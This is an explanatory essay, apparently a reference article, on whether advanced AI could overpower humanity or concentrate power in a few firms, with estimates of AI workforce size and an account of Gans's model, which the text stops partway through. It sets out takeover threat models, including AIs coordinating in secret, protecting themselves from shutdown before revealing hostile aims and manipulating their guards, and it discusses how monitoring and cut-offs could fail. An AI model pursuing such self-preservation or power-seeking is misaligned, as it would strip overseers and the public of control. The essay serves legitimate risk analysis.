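# Could AI outgrow human power, and does it matter that a few firms control it?

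## What does it mean to say that AI could overpower humanity?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that would otherwise require human thought, such as programming, planning and scientific research. Some researchers expect it to match or surpass people at nearly all such work, but they disagree about the main danger this would create. One group thinks advanced AI could become powerful enough to defeat all of humanity acting together. Another worries more that the few people or firms controlling such AI might use it to rule everyone else. The evidence for the two dangers is partly different, and a remedy for one can make the other worse, though public debate often treats them as a single fear of "AI taking over".

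### Two claims

The claim that AI could overpower humanity means that advanced AI could defeat all of humanity if it tried, either by itself or at someone's direction. Whether it ever would try is a separate question. Holden Karnofsky, a grantmaker who writes about AI risk, deliberately separates the two in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on his blog, Cold Takes. He asks readers to suppose that people, "for some weird reason", keep building AI systems that work together to overthrow humanity, and then considers only whether the attempt would succeed. By defeat he means that everyone ends up dead, enslaved or forcibly contained. He does not count manipulation or misinformation.

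Karnofsky starts with whether AI could overpower humanity because very few things on Earth could end civilization if they "tried". He argues that anyone about to build another should have to explain why it would be safe. That seems fair, but it only establishes who has to make the case, not how likely AI is to end civilization. Similarly, a country's missiles could destroy a neighbour's cities, but the neighbour can't infer much from that alone about whether anyone will launch them.

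The concentration claim is that advanced AI could give a small group of people lasting and unchecked power over everyone else. In this scenario, the AI does what its owners want. The nonprofit 80,000 Hours, which ranks global problems and gives career advice, describes the end point in *Extreme power concentration* as a world where a small number of people make all the important decisions about the future. No institution has that much control today, not even the most powerful government, and no company earns as much as 1 percent of world GDP.

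Either claim can be true without the other. Suppose that ten thousand companies and governments run similar AI systems and none can dictate to the rest. Power over AI is then not concentrated, yet the systems might still overpower humanity if they acted together against it. Karnofsky makes this point against the hope that many owners would produce a balance of power. He thinks the outcome depends on the total number and resources of the AIs compared with those of people.

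Suppose that AI could never win a fight against a united world, but that it does most paid work and supplies most tax revenue, and that a dozen executives and officials direct all of it. The world may never unite against them, because they hold their positions through contracts and public offices and control the AI advisers that teach most people about politics. 80,000 Hours tells a fictional story, set between 2029 and 2035, in which the executives of AI companies steer a government council through the systems that draft and evaluate its proposals, without ever needing to use force. A ruling group has to prevail only over people who are divided, which is much easier than defeating everyone at once.

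Both claims require highly capable AI. Misaligned AI pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend, and 80,000 Hours observes that some of the dynamics that could let it seize power could also serve the people who control AI. The remedies differ, though. Better methods for making AI obey would reduce the risk of an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control against the wishes of the people they ought to serve, but an obedient AI workforce would also help a person trying to seize power. Spreading AI among many owners would make it harder for one person to seize power, but the AIs themselves could still join together to do so.

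### How developers make AI models and who can use them

AI models are programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, computers repeatedly adjust these numbers, using examples and practice tasks, until the model performs well. Running a model means using the finished numbers to do a job, such as answering a question or fixing software. Training and running a model both require compute, the computing capacity of specialised chips in data centres.

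Training a leading model costs far more than running one copy of it. Karnofsky compares this with Windows, which Microsoft spent heavily to develop but which costs a household very little to run. So a company with enough compute to train a model can use the same machines to run a great many copies once training ends. He estimates that the machines used to train the first human-level system could run several hundred million copies for about a year each.

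A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. These companies mostly keep the parameters of their best models private. Customers send requests to the company's servers, so the company can monitor, limit or end their use. It can also keep a model for itself, and 80,000 Hours notes that companies already use some models without releasing them to the public. An open-weight model is one whose parameters the developer has published. Anyone with enough hardware can run it, and the developer cannot take it back. The way a developer releases a model can therefore greatly affect who gains power from it, even when the model's abilities are the same.

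### Power, intelligence and skill at tasks

Power is the ability to bring about outcomes, even when others resist. Intelligence is different, and writers disagree about how to define it. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) compared definitions of artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that rivals human intelligence, and found that they rest on incompatible values and assumptions. OpenAI's definition requires outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar proposed a test in which an AI must turn $100,000 into $1 million over several months. Another group of researchers excluded physical tasks from their definition. A system could meet one of these standards and fail another, and Suleyman and Bhaskar's test measures something close to power.

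A narrower meaning of "more intelligent" is more useful here. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, counts a system as more intelligent than humans if it is better at things like planning, learning, communicating, deducing and remembering. He explicitly leaves out "achieving objectives". Including it would make a more intelligent AI more powerful by definition, leaving nothing to investigate.

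Capability on tasks is different again. An AI may be able to find a flaw in a bank's software, but whether this gives it any power depends on whether it can reach the bank's network, whether the bank has already repaired the flaw, and what the police do afterwards. A brilliant strategist in a prison cell has intelligence and capability but hardly any power. Someone can also have plenty of power without much of either, for instance as heir to a throne. Carlsmith links capability to power by focusing on tasks that grant significant power "in today's world" to whoever performs them at an advanced level. His examples include scientific research, engineering, persuasion, and business, military and political strategy. The qualification matters because such skills give an advantage partly through being scarce. If everyone had an AI that excelled at engineering, that skill would give nobody much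 of an advantage.

Carlsmith also describes power as the sort of thing that helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of objectives, and Bales adopts that description in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*. Money and control over computing or energy technology both fit it. An account of how AI could overpower people has to explain how AI would come to hold these kinds of power.

People can also lose power without anyone else gaining it. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They point out that a farmer who cannot cook will go hungry even after a great harvest. On their account, people could lose control if AI only disrupted something like the food supply, even if no AI system or ruling group ended up in charge. That would be a serious harm, but it would not support either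 the overpowering claim or the concentration claim.

### Why the comparison is with humanity as a whole

An AI could outperform the cleverest person alive and still not outmatch humanity, because people dominate the planet through human collective power, meaning what they can do together through states, armies, firms, science and inherited knowledge. Carlsmith remarks that a single human without tools or education would plausibly fare worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. He therefore treats countries, corporations and cultures, equipped with technology, as the human actors that matter most. He adds that AI systems could also form groups and build technology, and that groups made up entirely of AIs would escape some of the limits that human members place on a corporation.

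The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew this distinction in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which brought the subject to a wide readership. He measures a growing AI against two baselines, which the economist Robin Hanson quotes in a review of the book on the blog Overcoming Bias. An AI reaches the "human baseline" when it matches the intellectual capability of a representative adult who has the information sources and technological aids available in developed countries. It reaches the "civilization baseline" when it matches "the combined intellectual capability of all of humanity". The second baseline is far higher than the first, and most comparisons of AI with people, such as exam scores, concern only the first.

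Bostrom applies the same standard to particular skills. He lists six that would help an AI take control of the world: improving its own intelligence, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. According to Katja Grace's 2014 reading-group notes, *Superintelligence 8*, he counts one of these as a "superpower" only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilization. An AI that hacks better than any living hacker would not have the hacking superpower if the world's security teams together could still keep it out.

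Bostrom's upper mark needs two adjustments before it can test the claim that AI could overpower humanity. First, it measures only thinking, while human collective power also includes factories, territory and soldiers. Second, it is fixed at the level humanity had reached when Bostrom wrote. Hanson objected that a fixed mark makes sense only if the rest of the world's tools barely improve while one project races ahead. In any real contest people would have AI of their own, so much depends on whose side those systems would be on. Karnofsky's case is strongest if AIs across the world coordinate, including the ones people are counting on for help. If those AIs stay loyal, a hostile AI would have to overcome them too.

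### How the argument developed

The publisher's summary of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* compares humanity's prospects with those of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on gorillas themselves. Bostrom expected the danger to come from an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do the research that improves AI and progress rapidly accelerates. He thought AI would probably take between minutes and a few years, rather than decades, to go from human level to far beyond it, and that a single project would probably gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world. Hanson replied the same year that he could see no plausible way for one project to improve so much faster than everyone else combined.

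Carlsmith's version puts less weight on sudden jumps and on a single winner. He sets out six premises, each of which assumes the ones before it:

1. By 2070 it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people.
2. Developers have strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. Building systems that would not seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that would, but that look attractive to deploy anyway.
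4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, with severe effects, say over $1 trillion in damage.
5. Their power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

The overpowering claim belongs to the fifth premise. It supports the idea that AI *could* disempower humanity, while the earlier premises have to explain why AI would try. A reader can fully accept the claim and still think the overall risk is small, because the probabilities of the six steps multiply. If each step were 80 percent likely, the whole chain would be about 26 percent likely. Carlsmith estimated the risk at roughly 5 percent by 2070, then raised his estimate to more than 10 percent in May 2022.

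In an essay from the same year, Karnofsky dropped another of Bostrom's assumptions, that the AIs would have to be far more intelligent than humans. He argued that AIs no more able than skilled people could overpower humanity if there were enough of them and they acted together. Dropping the assumption makes the claim easier to defend, but the claim now depends heavily on how many AIs there would be and what they could get hold of.

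From 2025, more of the work focused on people using AI to gain power over others. Some of it concerns AI-enabled coups, in which a small group seizes power using AI instead of human supporters. 80,000 Hours now considers extreme power concentration one of the world's most pressing problems, but knows of only a few dozen people working to reduce the risk. Other researchers have described gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence without any seizure of power, as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and government.

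### What the two claims depend on

Anyone who wants to judge the two claims has to work through a chain of questions:

1. Could AI systems do as much skilled work as humanity does, through sheer numbers or through better work?
2. Would that work turn into power, when experiments and factories take time and other people own the land and the weapons?
3. Would the power gather in a few hands or stay spread among many developers, owners and states?
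4. Could governments, courts, competitors or other AI systems restrain whoever held it, whether people or the AI itself?

If skilled work does not turn into power, both claims fail. If ownership of AI stays widely spread, the concentration claim fails, but the overpowering claim could still hold as long as AIs with different owners could act together. The available checks also differ. A court can fine a company or order it to open its records, but it can't do this to an AI system that has copied itself onto machines nobody knows about.

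## Could AI systems outnumber and out-resource people?

A company that owns an AI model capable of engineering can add the equivalent of a thousand engineers by running a thousand copies, if it has enough chips, instead of finding a thousand trained people. Karnofsky relies on this difference to argue that AIs could overpower humanity without being smarter than skilled people. In his Cold Takes essay, he compares such AIs to a huge, fast-growing population of highly skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilization using only the internet. He thinks anyone who would worry about those people should also worry about AIs without bodies.

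### Karnofsky's estimate

Karnofsky imagines an AI system that can do anything a person working remotely from a computer could do. To estimate how many copies its developer could run, he needs to know how much computation went into training it and how much one copy uses per second. Researchers measure computation in FLOP (floating-point operations), which are single steps of arithmetic. The estimate is then one division:

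copies running for a year = training compute ÷ (compute per second for one copy × seconds in a year)

He assumed 10³⁰ FLOP for training and 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for running one copy, adapting both figures from the researcher Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report. Dividing the first by the second gives 10¹⁶ seconds of work. A year has about 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds, so the developer could run a little over 300 million copies for a year each. Karnofsky puts the world's working-age population at about 5 billion, which makes the copies roughly 6 percent of it (his own range is 5 to 10 percent). They would also outnumber the US armed forces, including reserves, by more than 100 to 1.

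That comparison understates how much work the copies could do, because a copy that runs all year works 168 hours a week and a full-time employee works about 40. At that rate, 300 million copies would supply the hours of about 1.3 billion employees. The number of copies also depends on the length of the training run. If the machines did their 10³⁰ FLOP in three months, they could do four times as much in a year, enough to run well over a billion copies at once.

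The inputs are uncertain. Karnofsky assumes that running each copy takes a tenth of the compute in the Cotra report's central estimate. Using the central figure with the same training run would cut the number of copies to about 30 million. He also assumes about ten times as much training compute as the report expected to be available in 2036. He chose these values to represent human-level AI arriving fairly soon, and he says the report's central assumptions would give an even larger population. Oddly, the more compute it takes to train a human-level system, the more copies its developer can run afterwards, because the developer ends up with more machines.

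Real training runs are still far smaller. In mid-2026, Epoch AI, which tracks the computing resources behind AI, listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. By Karnofsky's formula, that much compute would support about 160,000 copies for a year. But training compute has grown about fivefold each year since 2020, and at that rate, going from Grok 4's level to 10³⁰ FLOP would take a little under five years. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* discusses runs of 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of the decade, or by the end of 2027 if a government pooled the country's resources. A run of that size would support about 95 million copies.

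Others have made similar estimates. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a passage quoted in *Counting AGIs* that the resources used to train a model could "run millions of instances of it", each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, from 2025, predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company will be able to run about a million superintelligent AIs on 6 percent of its compute, each thinking at 50 times human speed. Counting only speed, that is equivalent to 50 million people.

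Karnofsky and Amodei both assume that the machines used to train a model become available to run copies of it. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* calls this assumption "irregular". Cloud companies buy most of their compute to serve customers, and the profits from those customers have to cover experiments and training. A developer that used every chip to run copies would have none left to train the next model. These constraints probably lower the realistic number of copies by some multiple, though not by enough to change the argument if the starting figure is in the hundreds of millions.

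### How many workers can today's hardware match?

In October 2025, Epoch AI tried to measure an AI workforce based on what existing systems were doing. Its unit, the digital worker, is the amount of running AI that matches one human worker's output on tasks AI can already do. Epoch counted the tokens (short pieces of text, often a word or part of a word) that OpenAI's models produced in a day, then divided by the number of tokens that correspond to a day of human work.

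Epoch estimated OpenAI's daily token total in two ways. The first used the company's hardware for running models, about 480,000 H100-equivalents (one H100-equivalent is the peak performance of a single Nvidia H100 chip). Chips serving users reach only 5 to 30 percent of their peak speed, so Epoch put the hardware's output at about 10²⁵ FLOP a day. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, probably needed 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, which implies between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day. The second method used ChatGPT's traffic, perhaps 4 billion messages a day. If the average message took 4,000 tokens and outside software using the model added another quarter, the total was 20 trillion tokens. Epoch combined the two methods and got a median of 19 trillion. Google's models reportedly processed more than 30 trillion tokens a day that summer, so the figure is at least plausible.

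Converting tokens into workers is harder. People think at around 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens over an eight-hour day. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives 80 million workers. But a token of GPT-5's output may not be worth as much as a token of human thought, so Epoch also used software tasks from METR, which measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, or 800,000 to 8 million for a full working day of such tasks. By that measure, 19 trillion tokens equal only 2.4 to 24 million workers.

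Epoch combined the two conversions and got a median of 7 million digital workers, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The top of that interval is 750 times the bottom, so the median is best read as a rough order of magnitude. An older method, which divides available compute by the computing power of a human brain, gives a much lower figure. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, OpenAI's hardware matched only about 100,000 brains, about one-seventieth of Epoch's median. With Karnofsky's lower estimate of 10¹⁴, the hardware would match about a million.

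Seven million digital workers would be more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer, but only about 0.14 percent of the working-age population. Epoch concedes that this would be "peanuts" beside the world economy, even if each digital worker could fully replace a person. On the median estimate, a single leading company in 2025 had perhaps a fiftieth of the population that Karnofsky describes, and only for the tasks that GPT-5 could do.

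### Why an agent is a different unit from a worker

A year later, Epoch's Jason Li estimated how many AI agents the whole industry's chips could run at once. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) summarises the method. The supply of a special kind of fast memory limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make, so Li used actual and projected memory shipments from 2025 through 2027 to calculate how many top-end Nvidia chips the industry could build, then multiplied by the number of agents each chip could run. The full report, listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, gives a range of 33 to 171 million agents for the most capable models. The same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper Chinese open-weight model.

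An agent in this estimate is one continuously running session of a model that works through tasks by itself, such as the models behind Claude Code. The estimate shows how many sessions the chips could keep running. It doesn't measure how much useful work each one does. Li and Bye convert sessions to workers using only the number of hours worked. An agent that never stops counts as about four full-time employees, so 33 to 171 million agents equal roughly 140 to 720 million employees. The cheaper model's agents would match the working hours of 8 billion people.

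Hours are a poor measure of output because they can overstate or understate it. An agent that spends the night on a hopeless approach still adds its hours to the total. Agents also get faster from one model to the next. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* reports that the model took about 40 minutes per task on a test of using ordinary computer software, compared with 75 for its predecessor, and succeeded more often. An agent running the newer model therefore does nearly twice as much work in the same time, but still counts as one agent.

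| Source | What it counts | On which hardware | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, Cold Takes, 2022 | Copies of a human-level system | The machines that trained it | About 300 million for a year |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Digital workers | OpenAI's chips for running models | 7 million (400,000 to 300 million) |
| Epoch AI, brain-based alternative | Human brains' worth of computation | The same chips | About 100,000 |
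| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Sessions of frontier models | Chips using memory shipped worldwide, 2025–2027 | 33 to 171 million |
| Li and Bye, October 2026 | Sessions of a cheaper model | The same chips | About 1.9 billion |

Dividing one row by another wouldn't give a valid growth rate, because Epoch's 2025 figure covers one company's actual traffic, while the 2026 figure covers what all the world's new chips could do if they only ran agents. Developers will need some of those chips for training, and delays in building data centres could hold up some of the rest.

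There may not be enough paying customers for so many agents. Li and Bye calculate that if only a fifth of this compute served paying customers at current prices, annual revenue would be between $2.6 trillion and $5.3 trillion. But if AI developers' revenue continues to grow fivefold each year, it will be closer to $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Unless demand grows faster or prices fall a lot, some of the chips will stand idle. Idle chips aren't obviously reassuring about who could overpower whom, because somebody could still use them to run agents.

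### How fast is the number growing?

Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run agents rose much faster than raw compute, which grew 2.6 times. (Inference means running a trained model.) The gap arises because memory often limits agents more than arithmetic does. A model writes one token at a time, and for each one the chips must read the model's parameters and stored data about everything earlier in the session. Long sessions therefore use up memory, and the chips spend much of their time moving data.

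Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated how many tokens a large open-weight model could produce on Nvidia's newest generation of chips, which made up about 40 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The chips could produce around 20 billion tokens a second with 8,000 tokens in each request, but only 500 million with 128,000, as in a long agent session. So chips with better memory can support many more agents without doing much more arithmetic.

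The same analysis estimated that capacity for a model of fixed size was growing by a factor of 3.4 a year, and found signs that demand was growing about tenfold. In May, Epoch warned of a shortage, but by October Li and Bye were worried about a possible glut. The two forecasts can't both be right for the same year, and the disagreement suggests that people know little about demand.

Meanwhile, AI of a given ability is getting cheaper. David Roodman and Luke Emberson found that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen by about 47 percent per quarter over the past three years (reported in Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). At that rate, work that costs $10 today would cost about 80 cents in a year, a 13-fold fall. *The Price of Progress* (2025), by Neil Thompson of MIT and co-authors, found a slower fall of 5 to 10 times a year.

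Multiplying this fall in price by the growth in hardware would overstate how quickly the AI population can expand, because better chips contribute to both trends and some of the fall comes from market forces rather than savings in compute. The fall also applies only to abilities that AI already has. Thompson and co-authors point out that much of the recent progress on benchmarks has depended on using more expensive models. This year's best model may therefore cost as much as ever, even though last year's quickly becomes cheap. A developer can choose between a very large population of older or smaller models and a smaller population of its best ones.

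### Can AI do the work?

These counts matter for Karnofsky's argument only if each AI can stand in for a person. In November 2026 Kelly Hong of Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's own work. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on Epoch's general capability index, but none met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee. A month earlier, Hong and Greg Burnham had found that leading models handled well-defined tasks reliably but failed at the more open-ended parts of the job.

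Epoch is one small research organisation, so its results may not apply to an accounting firm or a software company. But evidence from freelance work is similar, and it also shows fast improvement. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and human evaluators judge whether a paying client would accept the results. When the test came out, the best agent completed 2.5 percent of projects to that standard. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent by mid-2026. Even a very high score would leave some doubt, because Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in such tests are too self-contained to show that AI could do a whole profession from start to finish.

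An agent that needs a person to define its task and check the result adds to that person's output rather than replacing them, and the number of available supervisors limits how many agents are useful. A good deal of AI work in 2026 is like this, so the agent counts in the table overstate the current independent workforce. This need for supervision doesn't refute Karnofsky, who was writing about a future system that can do everything a remote worker can. A group of AIs trying to defeat humanity also wouldn't need every job skill, such as architecture or animation, and an average over all jobs could hide great strength in the much narrower set it would need.

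Adding up workers also assumes that their efforts combine well. Phil Trammell of Epoch AI argued in July 2026 that even millions of automated researchers might make limited progress, because someone has to divide the work, coordinate it and combine the results. Human organisations have the same trouble, and adding people to a late project often does little to speed it up. AIs may have an advantage because copies could share what they learn much more easily than people can. Nobody has yet run an AI workforce of this size, so it's hard to say whether easier sharing would outweigh the difficulty of coordination.

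Karnofsky stipulates that the copies would act together, and adds only that AIs would have many ways to communicate. But AIs that can communicate may still want different things, and those working for rival companies might not cooperate at all. In that case, the total number of AIs would be a poor measure of any one side's strength.

### From digital work to physical resources

Karnofsky expects a large AI population to become rich. Each AI might have the skills of a highly paid scientist, engineer or trader, so together they could build a "virtual economy" at least as big as the human one and use the proceeds to buy more hardware. But those skills are well paid partly because few people have them. Epoch AI estimated that an hour of debugging costs $50 to $100 with a software engineer and $1 to $10 in tokens with GPT-5. If hundreds of millions of AIs offered the same service, competition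 should push the price towards the lower figure, and each AI would earn far less than an engineer does now. The company that owns the AI would also receive the money, at least until the AI found a way to keep it.

Money alone doesn't produce equipment quickly either. The Hyperdimensional blog post *Where We Are Headed* stresses that once something has been discovered, learning to manufacture it in bulk is separate and expensive work. Its author expects AI to speed up this work in many ways but not to automate it. If that's right, a huge digital workforce might think of a new weapon or robot in weeks and still wait years for the factories.

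Karnofsky describes a more plausible way for AI systems to gain resources than buying them. He expects people to give AIs control of physical things voluntarily, because it is profitable, until AIs run large numbers of vehicles, robots and perhaps military drones. They wouldn't have to build a rival economy because they would already be operating much of the existing one. The early stages of this are visible in office work. In a survey of 1,106 employed US adults by Epoch AI and the pollster Ipsos, one in five said they now give AI tasks they once gave to a coworker or contractor. People could delegate office work and still stop well short of handing over drone fleets, and the argument about resources depends heavily on whether they do.

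### Could people just switch the machines off?

AI runs on servers that people power, cool and repair. Karnofsky accepts that this dependence would make it harder for AIs to disempower humans. If everyone could see what was happening, he says, people could attack or shut down the few places where most of the servers are. He still takes little comfort from this, because people would have to recognise the danger in time, agree on what it was, and be willing to lose whatever the AIs were doing for them. He thinks a large population of capable AIs would probably find a way to protect itself from shutdown before revealing any hostile aim.

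He expects some warning signs, but compares the situation to a revolution, in which rebels mostly avoid hopeless isolated attacks and then move quickly once they see a chance of winning together. Scattered incidents of AI misbehaviour might therefore not persuade anyone to give up a profitable technology. He also doesn't think that running only a few AIs would remove the danger, because the world would still be full of chips that could run more.

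The physical size of data centres gives people an advantage. According to Epoch AI, the largest known site in mid-2026 was equal to roughly 700,000 H100 chips, with 1.1 gigawatts of power and $35 billion in capital costs. At the ratio in Epoch's 2025 estimate, such a site could support about 10 million digital workers. A population of 300 million would then need some thirty of these sites, each drawing about as much electricity as a million US homes. It would be very hard to hide that many sites or keep them running without human help. Karnofsky's claim that a relatively modest amount of property could house a huge AI population looks wrong on 2025 figures.

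Shutting down AI systems may become harder over time. As running AI of a given ability takes less hardware, the same number of systems fits into fewer buildings, and shutting down the largest sites removes a smaller share of the danger. A shutdown will probably also become more disruptive. In 2026, an outage of every AI data centre would be expensive and embarrassing. If AI later runs hospitals, power grids and supply chains, the people deciding whether to shut it down will hesitate for much longer because they will want to be very sure before they act.

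The off switch gives even less protection against people who misuse AI. Someone who uses an obedient AI workforce to gain power over others has no reason to turn it off, and may be the only person who can.

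## Does greater ability bring greater power?

Hundreds of millions of skilled AIs would still be weak if they couldn't get money, machines or people's cooperation. The claim that AI could overpower humans and the claim that it could concentrate power in a few firms both assume that being good at tasks leads to getting one's way in the world. Writers who fear an AI takeover mostly think this happens easily, while their critics think it is hard because it depends on laws, firms and governments that cleverness alone doesn't control.

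### Bostrom's six abilities

Bostrom's list of six skills is the best-known attempt to fill in the step, but each skill also depends on something outside the AI.

| Ability | What it could bring | What it still depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Strategizing | Plans that reach distant goals and defeat clever opponents | Someone or something that can carry out the plans |
| Social manipulation | Help from people, firms and governments, including the AI's own guards | People who will listen and who have something to give |
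| Hacking | Other people's computers, money and machinery | Flaws that the owners haven't yet fixed |
| Technology research | New weapons, surveillance systems and tools | Laboratories, materials, factories and time |
| Economic productivity | Money, which buys services and influence | Customers, and a way to keep the proceeds |
| Improving its own intelligence | More of the other five | Compute, and experiments that take time |

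Bostrom singles out self-improvement because a system that excelled only at that could use it to acquire the other five skills. The others also support one another. A system that earns money can pay for research, and one that persuades an engineer may gain access to a laboratory. So the dependencies in the last column protect well against an AI with one or two of these skills, but much less against one with all six.

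The usual argument that skill on that scale would bring control is a comparison with gorillas. Gorillas are much stronger than people, but people gained power over them by being more intelligent. If a fairly small advantage in thinking put one species in charge of the others, an AI with a similar advantage over people could end up in charge of them.

### Same brains, very different power

Human history makes this argument look much weaker. People with brains about the size of ours lived as foragers for well over 100,000 years before anyone farmed, and much of humanity's power over the planet dates from the last few centuries. Brains hardly changed in that time, so they can't explain why power grew so much. The knowledge, tools and institutions that each generation inherited did change. A forager's baby brought up in modern Toronto could become a chemical engineer. On this view, humans have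 power over gorillas because of human civilization, and the cleverness of individual humans has little to do with it.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI's effects depend on power rather than intelligence. They reject the familiar picture that ranks species by intelligence and puts AI far beyond humans, partly because nobody can measure such different things on one scale. They say people have gained power mainly through technology. Modern humans can alter the planet's climate, so in a sense they are already "superintelligent" compared with their ancestors.

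*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar history to the AI models themselves, comparing them to print, markets and bureaucracies, which all let people use information that others have gathered. A market price compresses the circumstances of thousands of producers into one number, and a large model likewise compresses an enormous body of writing into something people can question and rearrange. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is therefore drawing indirectly on what thousands of earlier applicants wrote. Such technologies can change society a great deal without acting on their own, as print did when it helped bring about the French Revolution.

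Part of this argument is outdated, because developers now run large models as agents that search for information, act on it and correct their own work for hours at a time. Farrell and colleagues wrote in March 2025 that large models are fundamentally different from agents, which perceive a changing world, revise their beliefs and set new goals, and that making the models bigger wouldn't change this. Agents built on these models still mostly pursue goals that people give them, but the comparison with a library catalogue no longer fits very well.

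A third version of this argument is in *What General Intelligence Requires*, by Bakshi (2026), a lawyer in New Delhi. He argues that even one individual's intelligence depends on a group having institutions, incentives, and a way to pass on knowledge. He draws on the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who holds that a population's "collective brain" does more of the adapting and problem-solving than any single mind. Bakshi sorts 23 constraints on general intelligence into levels, from computation up to law and economics. He argues that progress on one level doesn't carry over to the next, so bigger models alone won't produce general intelligence.

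He concedes that humans are the only general intelligence anyone can study, so it is hard to distinguish what any general intelligence would need from what humans happen to have. His legal examples are more useful for thinking about power. Law distinguishes participants, who can testify or make a contract, from tools, so even a very well-drafted contract is worthless if no court recognises the party that signed it.

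### What an AI could inherit

Human history shows that good brains aren't enough for power, but it doesn't show that they are unimportant. Gorillas had just as long to build up a culture, but theirs never accumulated as ours did. Some difference in the ability to learn and pass on knowledge probably allowed human culture to accumulate, even if the benefits took a very long time to arrive.

An AI wouldn't need as long as humans did to build up knowledge, because training gives it much of what people have already recorded. Farrell and colleagues treat this dependence on human writing as a reason not to see models as rival minds, but it also suggests that AI could skip the slow work of accumulating that knowledge. Once a model is trained, developers can copy it, whereas people need decades to train each new generation of experts.

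People can also give AI access to their institutions. An AI that works for a company doesn't need legal standing, because the company's officers can sign whatever it drafts. Bakshi's legal barrier would therefore hinder an AI acting alone far more than a person or firm acting through AI. More generally, if power lies in institutions, an AI without one is weak, but people who already run a powerful institution may become much stronger by adding AI to it.

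Narayanan and Kapoor point out, though, that much of what organisations know is not written down, so AI does not inherit it. An AI would have to learn it on the job, perhaps separately in each organisation. They contrast AlphaZero, a program that mastered board games in hours by playing against itself, with self-driving cars, which took more than two decades because each round of learning on real roads had to be safe. New knowledge about medicine or economic policy often requires experiments on people, and societies limit how fast those can go.

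### Can people keep ability from turning into power?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's capabilities to keep increasing indefinitely. They disagree with people who fear superintelligence about how to prevent a loss of human control. Greater capability may give AI systems more power, and more power may lead to that loss. Those who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone can stop very capable systems from gaining power, so they try to make sure that powerful systems' goals match people's. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop capable systems from gaining that power, using methods that engineers already know. A company can give a system access only to what its task requires, monitor what it does, and install automatic cut-offs that stop it when something goes wrong.

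Later that year, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they again argued that many limits on an AI's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. For example, a drug-discovery AI that became twice as good at chemistry would still have no licence to test drugs on patients.

Limits on AI work only if the people who set them can keep up with it. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can, because they will have AI too, and see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who use it. But they admit that a human chess player working with a chess program can hardly do better than accept its moves. If military planning or scientific research came to resemble chess, the human partner would do little except approve the AI's decisions, and a competitor that stopped requiring approval would move faster. Narayanan and Kapoor expect few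 tasks to be like chess, since few require superhuman speed.

They also explicitly exclude military AI from their analysis, because it involves secret capabilities and needs separate treatment. That is reasonable for an essay about ordinary technology, but it leaves out the most direct way to overpower anyone.

### Gans's model of an AI that has to buy its power

Many stories of AI takeover begin with an AI that is already stronger than everyone else. The economist Joshua Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, considers how an AI would become that strong. In his model economy, a stronger agent can take everything from a weaker one, so nobody needs to trade. An AI that was stronger than every person and could always use more resources would end up with all the resources. Gans's example is an imaginary AI, made famous by Bostrom, whose only goal is to make as many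 paperclips as possible.

A newly built AI has no strength, however. It has to spend resources to gain some, and it gets those resources from agents it can already beat. Gans ranks people from 0 (weakest) to 1 (strongest) and writes c(y) for the cost of reaching strength y. The AI then chooses the y that gives it the largest gain:

net gain = total holdings of everyone weaker than y − c(y)

An AI gains by becoming strong enough to take from the next strongest person as long as that person owns more than the resources needed to gain the extra strength. If this holds for everyone up to the strongest person, the AI ends up with everything. But it can only use what it has already taken to gain strength for each step, so the first step must require almost no resources.

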